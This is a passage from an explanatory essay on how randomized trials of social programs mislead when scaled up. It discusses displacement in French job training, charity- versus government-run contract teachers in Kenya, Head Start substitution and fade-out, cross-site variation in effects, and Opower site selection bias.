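If some experienced teachers also leave for openings elsewhere and new teachers take 8 of the 12 classes, the gain is zero. *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, an earlier working paper by Jepsen and Rivkin, reported a similar range. In schools with mostly black students, weaker teaching offset part of the benefit of smaller classes, and in some cases all of it.

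This evidence is weaker than STAR's. A school that loses its experienced teachers may be getting worse in other ways, which would make new teachers look worse than they are. The loss should also shrink somewhat as the new teachers learn the job. Smaller classes helped in California too, so the finding does not overturn STAR. But legislators could not learn from the trial how good the next several thousand teachers would be.

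### More applicants for the same jobs

When a program expands, its participants may also be competing for too few jobs or other openings. If a program teaches someone to write better job applications, that person may get a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant. Economists call this a displacement effect. An ordinary trial counts the job as a gain. If the other applicant is in the control group, the trial in effect counts it twice, because the program group's success rate rises and the control group's falls.

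Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed a trial in France to detect displacement. The program offered young, educated job seekers help finding work. The researchers first randomly decided what share of eligible people in each of 235 local labor markets would be assigned to it: none, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. They then randomly assigned individuals within each market. This gave them two groups of untreated people, those who had to compete with program members and those in markets without the program.

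Suppose 20 percent of job seekers find stable work in markets without the program. In markets where half of them get help, 24 percent of the helped and 18 percent of the unhelped find it. Out of 100 job seekers, that is 12 helped and 9 unhelped people, or 21 in total, so the program creates one extra job. A trial inside such a market would report an effect of 6 percentage points, which seems to mean 3 extra jobs, since 50 people got help. The apparent gain beyond the one extra job comes from jobs moving from unhelped to helped people.

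These numbers are made up, but the French results followed a similar pattern. After eight months, people assigned to the program were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. Crépon and colleagues found that the gains did not last and came partly from displacing eligible job seekers who had not received help. This displacement was worse in weak labor markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. They concluded that the program had very little net benefit.

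Displacement is a much smaller worry for test scores than for jobs, because one child learning to read does not stop another from learning. In AI studies, a tool that improves job applications could produce large uplift in a trial but few extra jobs in the economy, whereas a tool that helps people find errors in their own code need not make anyone else's code worse.

### The same contract from two employers

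In Kenya, researchers tested what happens when a government runs a type of program previously run by a charity. Public primary schools had too few teachers, and most teachers were civil servants with secure jobs. Earlier trials had suggested that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers cost much less than civil servants, and they had a reason to work hard because they could lose their jobs.

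Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 schools into three equal groups. The first group got no extra teacher. In the second, the charity World Vision managed the hiring and supervision of a contract teacher, and in the third, the Ministry of Education did. The program ran for 17 months from June 2010. The contracts were the same in both groups, and most posts paid $67 a month, compared with an average of $261 for civil service teachers.

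The table gives effects on combined math and English scores in standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

| How the researchers adjusted for starting scores | Charity | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| School's average score before the program | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Change within each school | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

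Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted estimates, in which the charity's teachers raised scores and the government's had no effect. The adjustment matters so much because the schools that the lottery assigned to the government happened to start with scores about 0.11 standard deviations higher, so similar final scores meant less progress. The researchers checked for errors in the lottery and the tests and found no serious ones. Adjusting is reasonable, but a gap that depends on it is weaker evidence than one that appears with or without it. With the first adjustment, the gap is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

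The government handled the basic tasks about as well as the charity. It found a teacher for 88 percent of its schools, against 86 percent for the charity, and the two groups of schools put the teachers in the right grades about equally often. But the government's teachers waited an average of three months for late pay, compared with two at the charity's schools. The government also made fewer monitoring visits, and its schools hired more friends and relatives of existing staff. Of these differences, only the pay delays had a statistically significant link to smaller gains in test scores.

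The expansion caused a bigger problem. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and organized a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, yet 38 percent of those working for the government said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those working for the charity. Teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to fear the end of a short contract.

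Test scores fit this explanation. Among government-run schools, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations lower where the union had been in contact with the school or teacher, and about 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 contract teachers also worked. Charity-run schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap between the two employers to the political reaction. This estimate is tentative because contact with the union was not randomly assigned, and the union may have been more active in schools that already had problems. But a small pilot would have been unlikely to provoke a national strike, so it probably would not have revealed this effect.

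Governments may still be able to run such programs successfully. The trial also varied pay, who did the hiring, and whether the school's management committee was trained to supervise the teacher. The government's best combination was higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee, which raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, though only four schools received it, so the exact figure is unreliable. The national program, however, left out the committee training and did not make contract renewal depend on performance. The most similar government-run version in the trial had an estimated effect of −0.25 standard deviations, which also came from four schools and was not statistically significant.

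### Where contract teachers worked again

The charity's result replicated earlier findings. Bold and colleagues compare it with two previous trials, one by Esther Duflo and colleagues in western Kenya and one by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman in Andhra Pradesh, India. The raw effects are hard to compare because the trials differed in length and in how many of the tested pupils had a contract teacher.

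| Trial | Reported effect | Pupils and period it covers | Rough effect per pupil taught, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Kenya | 0.30 | The contract teacher's own class, 19 months | 0.19 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 0.15 | The whole school, about a quarter taught by the contract teacher, two years | 0.30 |
| Kenya, charity-run schools | 0.18 | Two grades that shared one teacher, 17 months | 0.25 |

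For the charity-run schools, the conversion doubles the effect because the teacher's time covered two grades, then scales it to a year:

0.18 × 2 × 12/17 ≈ 0.25

The last column is accurate only if learning builds up evenly over time and pupils in other classes gained nothing. The trials also used different tests. Even so, three trials in two countries found gains of broadly similar size. The Indian schools decided how to use their extra teachers, and Bold and colleagues think conditions there were arguably closer to those in Kenya's government-run schools. Charity management may therefore not be essential to the program.

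Kenya's government has had more success with Tusome, a national literacy program with American funding that built on earlier literacy and numeracy programs. *Scaling up successfully* (Piper, Destefano and colleagues, 2018) presents it as an exception to the country's long record of failing to expand good pilots. Straight Talk on Evidence, which reviews the results of social trials, cites Per Scholas, an American job-training program for low-income workers, as a case where a later trial again found a large effect. CET's disappointing second trial therefore does not show that job training cannot be copied.

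## Head Start and other preschools: a changing comparison group and fading test scores

Head Start, the largest early-childhood program in the United States, offers free preschool, health services and meals to young children, most of them from families below the poverty line. The federal government launched it in 1965 as an eight-week summer program, and by 2013 it enrolled about 900,000 three- and four-year-olds at a cost of $7.6 billion a year. A national trial that began in 2002 found that Head Start raised children's test scores, but almost all of the gain had disappeared by the end of first grade, and many commentators concluded that the program didn't work. As in CET's second trial, though, many children in the control group received similar services elsewhere. Some preschool programs also seem to have improved people's adult lives even though their effects on test scores faded in childhood.

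### A trial at randomly chosen centers

*Head Start Impact Study* (Puma, Bell and colleagues, 2010) reports on a trial that Congress ordered in 1998. The evaluators chose sites at random, whereas evaluators usually have to work with sites that volunteer. They picked 84 of the agencies that run Head Start locally, then 383 of those agencies' centers, in 23 states. At an average center, a lottery gave 16 applicants a place and put 11 in the control group. The full sample was 4,667 children.

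Drawing centers at random removes most site selection bias, so the average effect should hold for Head Start as a whole. The main exception is the 15 percent of programs that had too few surplus applicants to form a control group. The trial provides no evidence about families in those places, who may have had other good options.

The lottery determined which children were offered a place, but some families didn't act according to the result. About 15 percent of the three-year-olds and 20 percent of the four-year-olds with an offer never attended. In the control group, 17 percent of the younger children and 14 percent of the older ones got into Head Start anyway, usually at a center outside the study. The younger control children could also enroll a year later, at age four, so for the younger group the trial tested the value of starting a year earlier.

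After one year, children offered a place in Head Start were better at naming letters than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both age groups. The gains in vocabulary were smaller. Among four-year-olds, the average score was at the 27th percentile nationally in the control group and the 31st in the Head Start group. Only the three-year-olds gained in math.

By the end of first grade, only one cognitive difference remained in each age group. Head Start children in the older group were ahead of the comparison group in vocabulary, and those in the younger group were ahead in oral comprehension, both by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level. Puma and colleagues compared the groups on about 20 cognitive measures, so one or two differences like these could easily have come from chance. The Administration for Children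 and Families' *Third Grade Follow-up to the Head Start Impact Study* (2012) again found a single cognitive effect in each age group.

*Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) reanalyzed the data with an index of tests that the children took every year. The table gives the effect of a Head Start offer in standard deviations.

| When the children took the tests | Entered the trial at three | Entered the trial at four |
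|---|---|---|
| End of first preschool year | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| End of second preschool year | 0.09 | – |
| End of kindergarten | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| End of first grade | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The younger group's drop from 0.19 to 0.09 looks like fade-out, but most of it came from control children who entered Head Start in the second year. At first, the offer raised the share of children who had attended Head Start by about 70 percentage points. A year later, the difference was only 36 points. Dividing each effect by the matching share gives the effect on children who attended because of the offer, which hardly changed:

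first year: 0.194 / 0.70 ≈ 0.28

second year: 0.087 / 0.36 ≈ 0.24

The real fade-out came during kindergarten in both age groups, though how complete it was is less certain. Kline and Walters (2015) point out in an earlier draft that the later estimates per child who attended are imprecise because so many families ignored their assignments. By first grade, the data were still compatible with gains of 0.2 standard deviations for the older children and 0.3 for the younger ones, about as large as the first-year effects.

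### Where the control children went

Among families not offered a Head Start place, 55 percent kept their child at home in the first year and 32 percent used another preschool. Among families with an offer, those shares were 10 and 8 percent. So about a third of the children whom the offer drew into Head Start would otherwise have gone to a different preschool. Many of these other preschools were also publicly funded, and their teachers were more likely than Head Start's to have a bachelor's degree.

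The measured effect is therefore an average of two comparisons. If s is the share of children drawn from other preschools, then

effect of attending = s × (effect compared with other preschools) + (1 − s) × (effect compared with home)

Kline and Walters estimate that Head Start raised first-year scores by 0.37 standard deviations compared with staying at home. Compared with other preschools, the estimate is −0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With s at 0.34, the formula gives

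0.34 × (−0.09) + 0.66 × 0.37 ≈ 0.21

Now suppose that more preschools open nearby and Head Start itself doesn't change at all.

| Share who would otherwise attend another preschool | Measured effect of attending Head Start |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| 34% (the trial) | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.00 |

In the last row, a trial would show no effect from Head Start, even though its classes are as good as in the first row.

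The lottery alone cannot produce the two separate estimates, because it did not assign control children to homes or preschools. Kline and Walters inferred them with a statistical model that uses differences in how some kinds of families responded to an offer. The model assumes that unmeasured traits, such as how badly a parent needs child care, are related to test scores in the same way in every group of families. They report that Avi Feller and colleagues, who looked only at vocabulary, also found a clear gain over home care and little gain over other preschools. Feller's estimate of the gain over home care was smaller, at 0.21. Two quite different models therefore show the same pattern, though the exact size of the shrinkage is uncertain.

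The 0.37 is the relevant estimate for a parent with no other preschool nearby. A government that wants to add Head Start places needs the 0.21, because some of the new children will come from other preschools. It should also count the money saved at those preschools. Kline and Walters put the cost of a Head Start place at $8,000 and assume that a place in a competing program costs taxpayers $6,000. If a third of new children come from such programs, each new Head Start place saves the public about $2,000 elsewhere. Counting this saving raises the estimated benefit per dollar of net public spending from $1.10 to $1.84.

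If the other preschools have waiting lists, they save no money when a child attends Head Start instead, because another child takes the empty seat. That second child may benefit from moving out of home care, but an ordinary comparison between the trial's two groups would miss this benefit.

Trials of anything people can get elsewhere have this problem, including trials of AI tools. The evaluator METR encountered it when its control group of software developers wanted to keep using AI.

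### Good centers and bad ones

Since local alternatives differ, Head Start's effects should differ between centers too. *Inputs in the Production of Early Childhood Human Capital* (Walters 2014) measured how much. More than half of the centers contributed fewer than ten children, so simple estimates for individual centers were nearly useless. One center appeared to raise scores by an implausible amount, almost 15 standard deviations. Walters assumed that the true effects followed a bell curve and estimated their spread directly.

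On a broad index of cognitive tests, the average effect of attending was 0.11 and the cross-site standard deviation was 0.18. For comparison, differences between teachers or between schools are typically around 0.1. Under the bell-curve assumption, 27 percent of centers had a negative effect, meaning that their children would have scored higher with the care they would otherwise have had. That percentage depends partly on the assumed curve. When Walters instead assumed a few distinct types of center, the standard deviation was 0.12 or 0.22, depending on the number of types.

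*Quantifying Variation in Head Start Effects on Young Children's Cognitive and Socio-Emotional Skills* (Bloom and Weiland, 2015) also found that some centers were much more effective than their local alternatives and others much less effective. The treatment contrast, including the difference in hours of care and in classroom quality, varied widely. *New Findings on Impact Variation From the Head Start Impact Study* (Morris, Connors and colleagues, 2018) reports that the effects of an offer on enrollment, including enrollment in high-quality care, had standard deviations of 21 to 28 percentage points across sites. An offer might therefore have moved nearly every child into a better classroom at one center but few at another.

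Walters then looked for center characteristics associated with larger effects. Full-day centers had cognitive effects about 0.14 standard deviations larger than other centers. Centers that made more than three home visits a year had larger effects on children's social skills and attention. Centers that drew an above-average share of their children from other preschools had cognitive effects about 0.1 standard deviations smaller, as expected from the substitution argument.

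The data did not support several popular explanations for why some centers did better than others. Centers with smaller classes, more experienced directors or more teachers with degrees did no better. Using High/Scope, the hands-on curriculum of the famous Perry Preschool program, didn't help either, although one of Perry's evaluators considered it central to that program's success. Together, all the measured characteristics, including the children's, explained about a third of the variation in cognitive effects.

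These features were not assigned to centers by lottery. A center that pays for smaller classes may have less to spend on something else that matters, which would hide the benefit of small classes. The class-size result doesn't refute Tennessee's STAR experiment, which did assign class sizes by lottery. But it suggests that an official cannot identify the good centers from a list of their resources.

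The effects also varied among children. Bloom and Weiland found that Head Start raised cognitive scores far more for Spanish-speaking children and others who knew little English. For children with limited English, the gains seemed to last at least until kindergarten or first grade, so they faded more slowly than the average shows.

### Why test-score gains fade

Fade-out is common in education. *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) summarizes evaluations of early-childhood programs in which the average effect fell by roughly half within a year after the programs ended, and by roughly half again over the next year or so. At that rate, a gain of 0.20 standard deviations would shrink to 0.10 and then 0.05, but Head Start's gains faded faster.

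The effects of programs for older children also fade. *How general is educational intervention fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) examined 87 randomized trials covering a wide range of skills and ages. Most of the effects faded, and the programs' main features did little to explain why some effects lasted and others didn't. A 2024 meta-analysis by Emma Hart and colleagues found that effects on social and emotional skills faded at similar rates to effects on academic skills over the first 6 to 12 months, though some educators had hoped the social and emotional effects would last longer.

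A review by Drew Bailey and colleagues, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational Intervention Effects*, found that misleading effect sizes do not appear to cause fade-out, and that changes in what the tests measure don't fully explain it. Effect sizes can mislead because researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation of children's scores. If program children stay 5 points ahead while the standard deviation grows from 10 points to 20 as they get older, the effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Later tests may also cover skills that the program never taught. But in the Head Start trial, Kline and Walters used the same two sets of tests every year, and the effect still vanished.

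Catch-up by the control children fits the Head Start data better than forgetting does as an explanation for the fading gains. By the end of kindergarten, 55 percent of the older Head Start group and 58 percent of its control group could recognize every letter. For the younger group, the figures were 65 and 64 percent. It is unlikely that many Head Start children had learned the alphabet and then forgotten it, so the control children more plausibly learned it in kindergarten.

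The control group caught up while children in both groups still had letters to learn. In a national sample that Puma and colleagues use for comparison, 95 percent of children knew all their letters by that age, and both groups in the trial were far behind that. The Head Start children therefore had room to extend their lead, but they did not.

If the control children catch up by first grade, the program only taught its children sooner what they would have learned by then anyway. Some people are reassured that children who missed the program eventually learn the same things, but Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* calls this view misleading. Learning earlier could still have some value, as starting work earlier did for the welfare recipients, but being able to name letters a year early is worth less than a year's wages.

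This suggests that gains might last if programs teach things children would not otherwise pick up. Researchers call skills that nearly every child eventually masters, like the alphabet, "constrained," and skills with no natural end point, like vocabulary, "unconstrained." Many expected effects on unconstrained skills to last longer. *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* (Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues, 2024) tested this with follow-ups 6 to 12 months after programs ended. It found no evidence that they did, and in some models effects on constrained skills lasted slightly longer. The two small differences left in Head Start's first-grade results were both in unconstrained skills, which fits the theory, but they are too weak to outweigh a meta-analysis.

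A third group of researchers blames the fading on the schools children attend after preschool. A kindergarten teacher who spends months on letters and counting helps the children who don't know them yet but holds back the ones who do. If this explanation is right, gains should last longer where children learn more in the following year.

Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, found the opposite in trials of a preschool math curriculum. Effects faded faster at sites where children learned more after the program ended. Good teaching may have helped the control children more, because they had more of the basics left to learn. The comparison between sites was not randomized, so it can't prove that good schools speed up fade-out, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better schools alone would preserve the gains. The size of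 the initial effect was the best predictor of the effect a year later, and once the researchers accounted for it, how closely a site followed the curriculum made little difference.

Parents and schools may also change how much they help a child who has been through a program. *On the Mechanisms of Intervention Effect Fade-Out* (Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a possible mechanism and concludes that researchers still need better study designs to separate the mechanisms. Most of the evidence fits catch-up by the comparison group, and weak tests explain little of the fading. Researchers mostly don't know why some programs' effects last.

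### Below zero in Tennessee

Every explanation so far predicts that an effect will shrink toward zero. In Tennessee's state preschool program, it went past zero.

Mark Lipsey, Dale Farran and Kelley Durkin followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to preschools that had more applicants than places and made offers by lottery. Among the 1,076 children tested individually, those who had attended the preschools were ahead at the end of the preschool year. The control children caught up in kindergarten and generally did better after that. In 2022, Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues reported that the children offered places scored lower than the control children on state tests from third through sixth grade, with the widest gap in sixth grade. The children offered places also had worse attendance, broke more school rules and were more likely to receive special education.

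Catch-up alone can't explain this result, because a control group that only catches up ends level with the program group. Substitution could explain it only if the control children's alternatives, at home or elsewhere, were better for them in the long run than the state's classrooms, which is possible. The program may also have spent too much time on drills, or given children an early dislike of school. The trial varied only the offer of a place, so we can't use it to separate these explanations. It does show that a program can raise test scores early and still do harm later.

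### Perry Preschool and gains in adulthood

The Perry Preschool Project in Michigan suggested the opposite. In the early 1960s, researchers randomly assigned 123 disadvantaged children to an intensive preschool program or a control group. Children in the program had daily classes with qualified teachers, who also visited their families at home. Walters reports that the program cost about $8,900 per child per year in 2006 dollars, compared with $6,800 for Head Start.

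The Perry program had raised children's IQ by nearly a full standard deviation at age five, but that effect largely disappeared within about four years of the program's end. The researchers followed the children for decades, and as adults the program group had more education, fewer problems with crime and higher earnings than the control group. In estimates that Kline and Walters list, earnings rose by very roughly 20 percent for men and 30 percent for women. An evaluator who stopped when the IQ effect faded would have missed these benefits and called Perry an expensive failure.

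Perry studied only 123 people from one place, so all such figures are imprecise, and the economist Michael Anderson has argued that only the girls gained significantly in the long run. Perry also predates most of the preschools that Head Start now competes with, so its control children had far fewer alternatives. Its results may be better evidence of how preschool compares with staying home than of what a new program would add in a city that already has many preschools.

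Evidence for Head Start's long-run effects comes mostly from comparing siblings. In 2009, David Deming found that children who had attended Head Start did better as young adults than siblings who hadn't, although much of their advantage in test scores had faded by adolescence. This method's weakness is that parents chose which child to send. If they sent one child because the family was doing better that year, that could account for some of the difference. In 2020, Remy Pages, Dylan Lukes and colleagues repeated Deming's analysis with ten more years of data and found no statistically significant effect on earnings. When they applied the same method to children born later, most of the estimated effects were negative. The alternatives to Head Start had improved in the meantime, but that would more naturally explain a smaller benefit than a harmful effect.

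Better evidence that gains can reappear comes from Boston, which used lotteries to fill places in its public preschools. Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters found that attending had no detectable effect on state test scores but raised the share of students who went to college on time by about 8 percentage points. In Tennessee's STAR experiment, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that the benefits of a better early classroom faded from later test scores but reappeared in adult earnings.

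A common explanation is that these programs changed something the tests don't measure, such as self-control or willingness to work. James Heckman and colleagues found that improvements in children's behavior accounted for a sizable part of Perry's adult effects. The explanation may be true of Perry, but it gives little reason to expect hidden gains from every program. Hart's meta-analysis found that social and emotional gains usually fade too, and in the Head Start trial, parents and teachers disagreed about whether the older children's behavior had improved.

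The result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on which year's test scores it uses. Kline and Walters based their favorable estimate for Head Start on first-year scores, partly because Chetty's work suggested that early scores predict adult earnings better than later ones do. They assumed that each standard deviation of first-year gain raises lifetime earnings by 10 percent. If third-grade scores are the better guide, Head Start's projected benefits almost vanish, and if Tennessee's pattern is typical, they could even be negative.

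Faded test scores therefore don't show whether a program has long-run effects. Officials could conclude from the third-grade results that Head Start does little for elementary school achievement, but not that it does nothing for earnings or crime. Supporters of a program with faded scores also cannot assume that benefits will appear later because they did in Perry. Only longer follow-up can show whether a particular program has later benefits. The children in the Tennessee trial have only recently reached adulthood, so it is too early to know whether their lower test scores will be followed by lower earnings.

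## How much effects differ between sites, and how the first sites mislead

Riverside County, the CET center in San Jose and the Perry Preschool became famous because their results stood out, which makes them a poor guide to how much effects usually differ between sites. *How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary* (Weiss, Bloom and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed individual records from 15 multi-site trials, from preschool to job training, and estimated the spread of true effects across sites in each. A version published in 2017 added a sixteenth trial. Some programs had much the same effect everywhere, but in others a quarter or more of the sites probably left people worse off than the local alternatives would have.

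The 15 trials are not a random sample either. Weiss and colleagues chose them because they had many sites, large samples and records the team could obtain. The smallest trial had about 1,400 people and the largest 69,000.

### Similar averages, different spreads

The reanalysis treats each site's true effect as a draw from a bell curve:

effect at site j = β + b

Here β is the average effect across sites, and b is the difference between a site's effect and that average. Across sites, b has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. As in the earlier model of the 59 welfare offices, a second level for the people within each site keeps chance error from inflating τ. The table gives some of the results.

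| Program and outcome | Sites | Average effect (β) | Spread of true effects (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-school reading classes, test scores | 25 | −0.02 standard deviations | 0.04 |
| Charter middle schools, first-year reading scores | 29 | −0.02 standard deviations | 0.15 |
| Career Academies, yearly earnings in first four years | 9 | +$1,883 | $0 |
| New York's small high schools, graduation in four years | 84 | +6.7 points | 11.5 points |
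| Welfare-to-work offices, yearly earnings | 59 | +$670 | $601 |
| Job Corps centers, fourth-year earnings | 100 | +$1,415 | $1,687 |

The first two programs have the same average effect, which is close to zero. That average roughly describes the after-school classes throughout, since the estimated spread between sites is small enough to be chance. The charter schools, which are publicly funded but free of many district rules, had effects in both directions that largely cancel out in the average. If their effects follow a bell curve, about 21 percent of the schools raised reading scores by more than 0.10 standard deviations and about 30 percent lowered them by more than that.

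Career Academies are small programs inside high schools that combine academic and vocational classes with placements at local employers. Their students earned 11 percent more than the control group in the first four years after they were due to graduate. Weiss and colleagues found no detectable variation between schools and took this as a sign of consistently large benefits. I would be more careful, because the trial had only nine schools. The standard error of the average effect is $660, which implies a standard error of about $2,000 for a single school. If the true effects had a standard deviation of $1,000, the nine estimates would scatter only about 12 percent more widely than if every school had the same effect, a difference too small to detect reliably with nine schools.

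New York City's small high schools had a large average effect and an even larger spread. These schools typically had fewer than 400 students, did not select on grades, and filled places partly by lottery. A school with no effect on graduation would be 6.7 points below the average, and

6.7 / 11.5 ≈ 0.58 standard deviations

About 28 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so at roughly 24 of the 84 schools, students who won a place were probably less likely to graduate on time than they would have been elsewhere. That share is close to the 27 percent of Head Start centers that Walters estimated to have negative effects. Both estimates assume that effects follow a bell curve across sites.

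The average gain has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so the mayor could be confident that the schools as a group raised graduation rates. A family with an offer from one school had much less evidence about that school's effect.

### Why some programs vary more than others

Weiss and colleagues look for the cause mainly in the treatment contrast. If it differs a lot between sites, effects should too. Its variance across sites has three parts:

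variance of contrast = variance of program services + variance of control services − 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance matters because a good site may serve both groups well. In the after-school math trial, children in both groups had about 162 hours of math a year in ordinary lessons, and the program raised after-school math from 11.4 hours to 59.8. Schools may have differed greatly in how well they taught the ordinary lessons, but that affected both groups alike, and the estimated τ was zero. A small high school in New York, by contrast, replaced the student's whole school day. Different organizations ran these schools according to their own ideas, and the control students had other teachers in other buildings.

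A precise program design should also reduce how much effects differ between sites. The after-school reading classes followed a detailed curriculum, and an outside organization monitored them closely, while the charter schools shared no curriculum, schedule or method of hiring teachers. These explanations are plausible, but Weiss and colleagues formed some of them after seeing the results, and the one or two examples they give for each don't count as tests.

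Tennessee's class-size experiment provides firmer evidence about one cause, differences between teachers. Its lottery assigned teachers as well as pupils, and many schools had several classes of each size, so the analysts could separate the effect of a small class from the effect of its teacher. Doing so reduced τ from 0.26 to 0.16 standard deviations in math and from 0.23 to 0.09 in reading. Around half of the apparent variation in the effect of small classes was therefore due to differences between teachers.

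Most trials do not allow this separation. In the Head Start trial, 71 percent of centers had eight or fewer children in the program group, so a center's measured effect may largely reflect one or two teachers. If those teachers leave, the center's past result is a poor guide to its next one.

Weiss and colleagues doubt that differences in participants explain much of the spread in effects between sites. Only 15 to 25 percent of the variation in students' achievement lies between schools, so most schools have a mix of strong and weak students. That argument is weaker for programs whose sites recruit very different people, as GAIN's counties did.

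### How much of the spread is noise

Chance error accounts for part of the spread between the 59 welfare offices. Bloom, Raudenbush and colleagues (2016), in *Using Multisite Experiments to Study Cross-Site Variation in Treatment Effects*, measured how large a part, using the relation

variance of the estimates = τ² + variance of the chance errors

The estimated effects on two years of earnings had a standard deviation of $1,209 across offices. After removing chance error, the researchers estimated the standard deviation of the true effects, τ, at $771. Only about 41 percent of the variance in the estimates (771²/1,209²) therefore reflected real differences between offices. The rest was noise, even with an average of more than a thousand people per office.

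In the raw estimates, 15 of the 59 offices appear to have lowered people's earnings. After the correction, only about 6 do, which is close to the 7 or 8 that a bell curve with this average and spread would give. But noise cannot explain all the variation, because the 95 percent confidence interval for τ runs from $527 to $1,049, well above zero.

The same reasoning gives a better estimate for a single office. Its own result is unbiased but noisy, while the average across offices is precise but ignores whatever is special about this one. The best guess combines them:

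best guess = λ × the office's estimate + (1 − λ) × the average

λ = τ² / (τ² + variance of the office's chance error)

For an office with a typical amount of error, λ is about 0.41. If its estimate is $2,000 above the average, the best guess is that its true effect is about $800 above. An office with few participants has a smaller λ, so its estimate moves further toward the average. The highest raw estimate was $4,217, but after this adjustment the estimates for several of the strongest offices are near $1,700, about twice the average.

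The economist Rachael Meager (2019) found a similar share of noise when she pooled seven randomized trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households), each run in a different country. About 60 percent of the apparent variation in effects was sampling error. The true effects varied only moderately, and the average effect on household businesses and spending was small and possibly negligible. A lender in an eighth country could therefore have learned a good deal from the first seven trials, mainly not to expect large effects.

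Eva Vivalt (2020) examined hundreds of evaluations of 20 kinds of development program and found large differences in effects among evaluations of the same kind of program. Programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or researchers, as happened with Kenya's contract teachers.

The two findings are compatible. Meager compared seven trials of a fairly similar product and could reanalyze their data in the same way. Vivalt's categories grouped programs that differed in design, who ran them and how researchers studied them, and accounting for such differences appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. How well results generalize therefore depends partly on how similar the grouped programs are.

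### How many sites a trial needs

Variation between sites also makes the average effect harder to measure. Evaluators plan a trial around its minimum detectable effect, usually the smallest true average effect that the trial would have an 80 percent chance of finding statistically significant at the 5 percent level. When people are randomly assigned within sites, it is approximately

MDE = M × √( (1/J) × [ τ² + (1 − ρ)(1 − R²)σ² / (n × T × (1 − T)) ] )

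J is the number of sites, n the number of people at each site, and T the share of those people in the program group. σ is the standard deviation of people's outcomes. ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between sites, and R² is the share of the variance within sites that background data, such as earlier test scores, can predict. The multiplier M is about 2.8 with many sites and larger with few.

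Weiss and colleagues work through a trial with 75 people per site, half of them in the program, with ρ at 0.20 and R² at 0.30. They measure outcomes in standard deviations, so σ is 1. The second term in the square brackets is then about 0.030. If τ is 0.16, as for the charter schools' second-year reading scores, 13 sites give

3.05 × √( (0.0256 + 0.0299) / 13 ) ≈ 0.20

A trial with 13 sites could detect an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations. If τ were only 0.04, as in the after-school reading trial, 8 sites would be enough. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take 46 sites with the larger τ and 27 with the smaller.

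Recruiting more people at each site shrinks only the second term, so with five sites and a τ of 0.16, the minimum detectable effect cannot fall below about 0.27. That is larger than most of the average effects on test scores in the reanalysis. Many AI uplift studies have only one site, so they cannot estimate τ.

The formula needs τ only when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about sites outside the trial. An evaluator interested only in the trial's own sites can leave τ out and use fewer sites.

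Measuring how much effects vary between sites takes a larger trial. Bloom and colleagues cite calculations that a trial needs about 20 sites with 100 people each, or 50 sites with 50 each, to detect a τ of 0.16. They also report that τ often lies between 0.10 and 0.25 in the 16 trials, so many smaller studies would miss variation of an ordinary size. Even if such a study finds no significant differences between sites, the next site may still differ from the others.

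Adding sites reduces chance error, but it does not remove site selection bias.

### The first ten utilities

Opower, an American company, designed letters to encourage households to use less electricity. Each letter compared a household's use with that of its 100 nearest neighbors in similar-sized homes and gave tips for saving energy. Utilities paid for the letters and sent them to randomly chosen customers. By February 2013, there had been 111 of these trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households.

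Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used these trials to test how well the early sites predicted the later ones. Conditions were unusually good for this. The first ten sites were spread around the country and included 508,000 households. Every utility sent much the same letter, and hardly anyone opted out. The data also covered household traits that might matter, such as home size and type of heating.

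The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent in the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26 percent in the next 101. Allcott adjusted for differences between the households using two standard methods, but the predictions for the later sites were still too high. They were off by 0.41 percentage points with one method and 0.66 with the other, which is a third to a half of the actual effect. In a national program, errors of that size would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

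One of the adjustments made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved more in the early sites, and they made up 36 percent of homes in the later sites, compared with 12 percent in the early ones. The method therefore predicted that the letters would work better at the later sites, but they worked less well. Across individual sites, predicted savings did not correlate positively with actual savings either.

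Chance accounts for only roughly a sixth of the variance in the 111 estimates, which had a standard deviation of 0.45 points and an average standard error of 0.18. Relative to their average, the true effects varied less than those of the welfare offices or New York's high schools, as one would expect of a standardized letter, and no site had a negative estimate. Even with this modest spread, the early results were seriously biased because they came mostly from sites at one end of the range.

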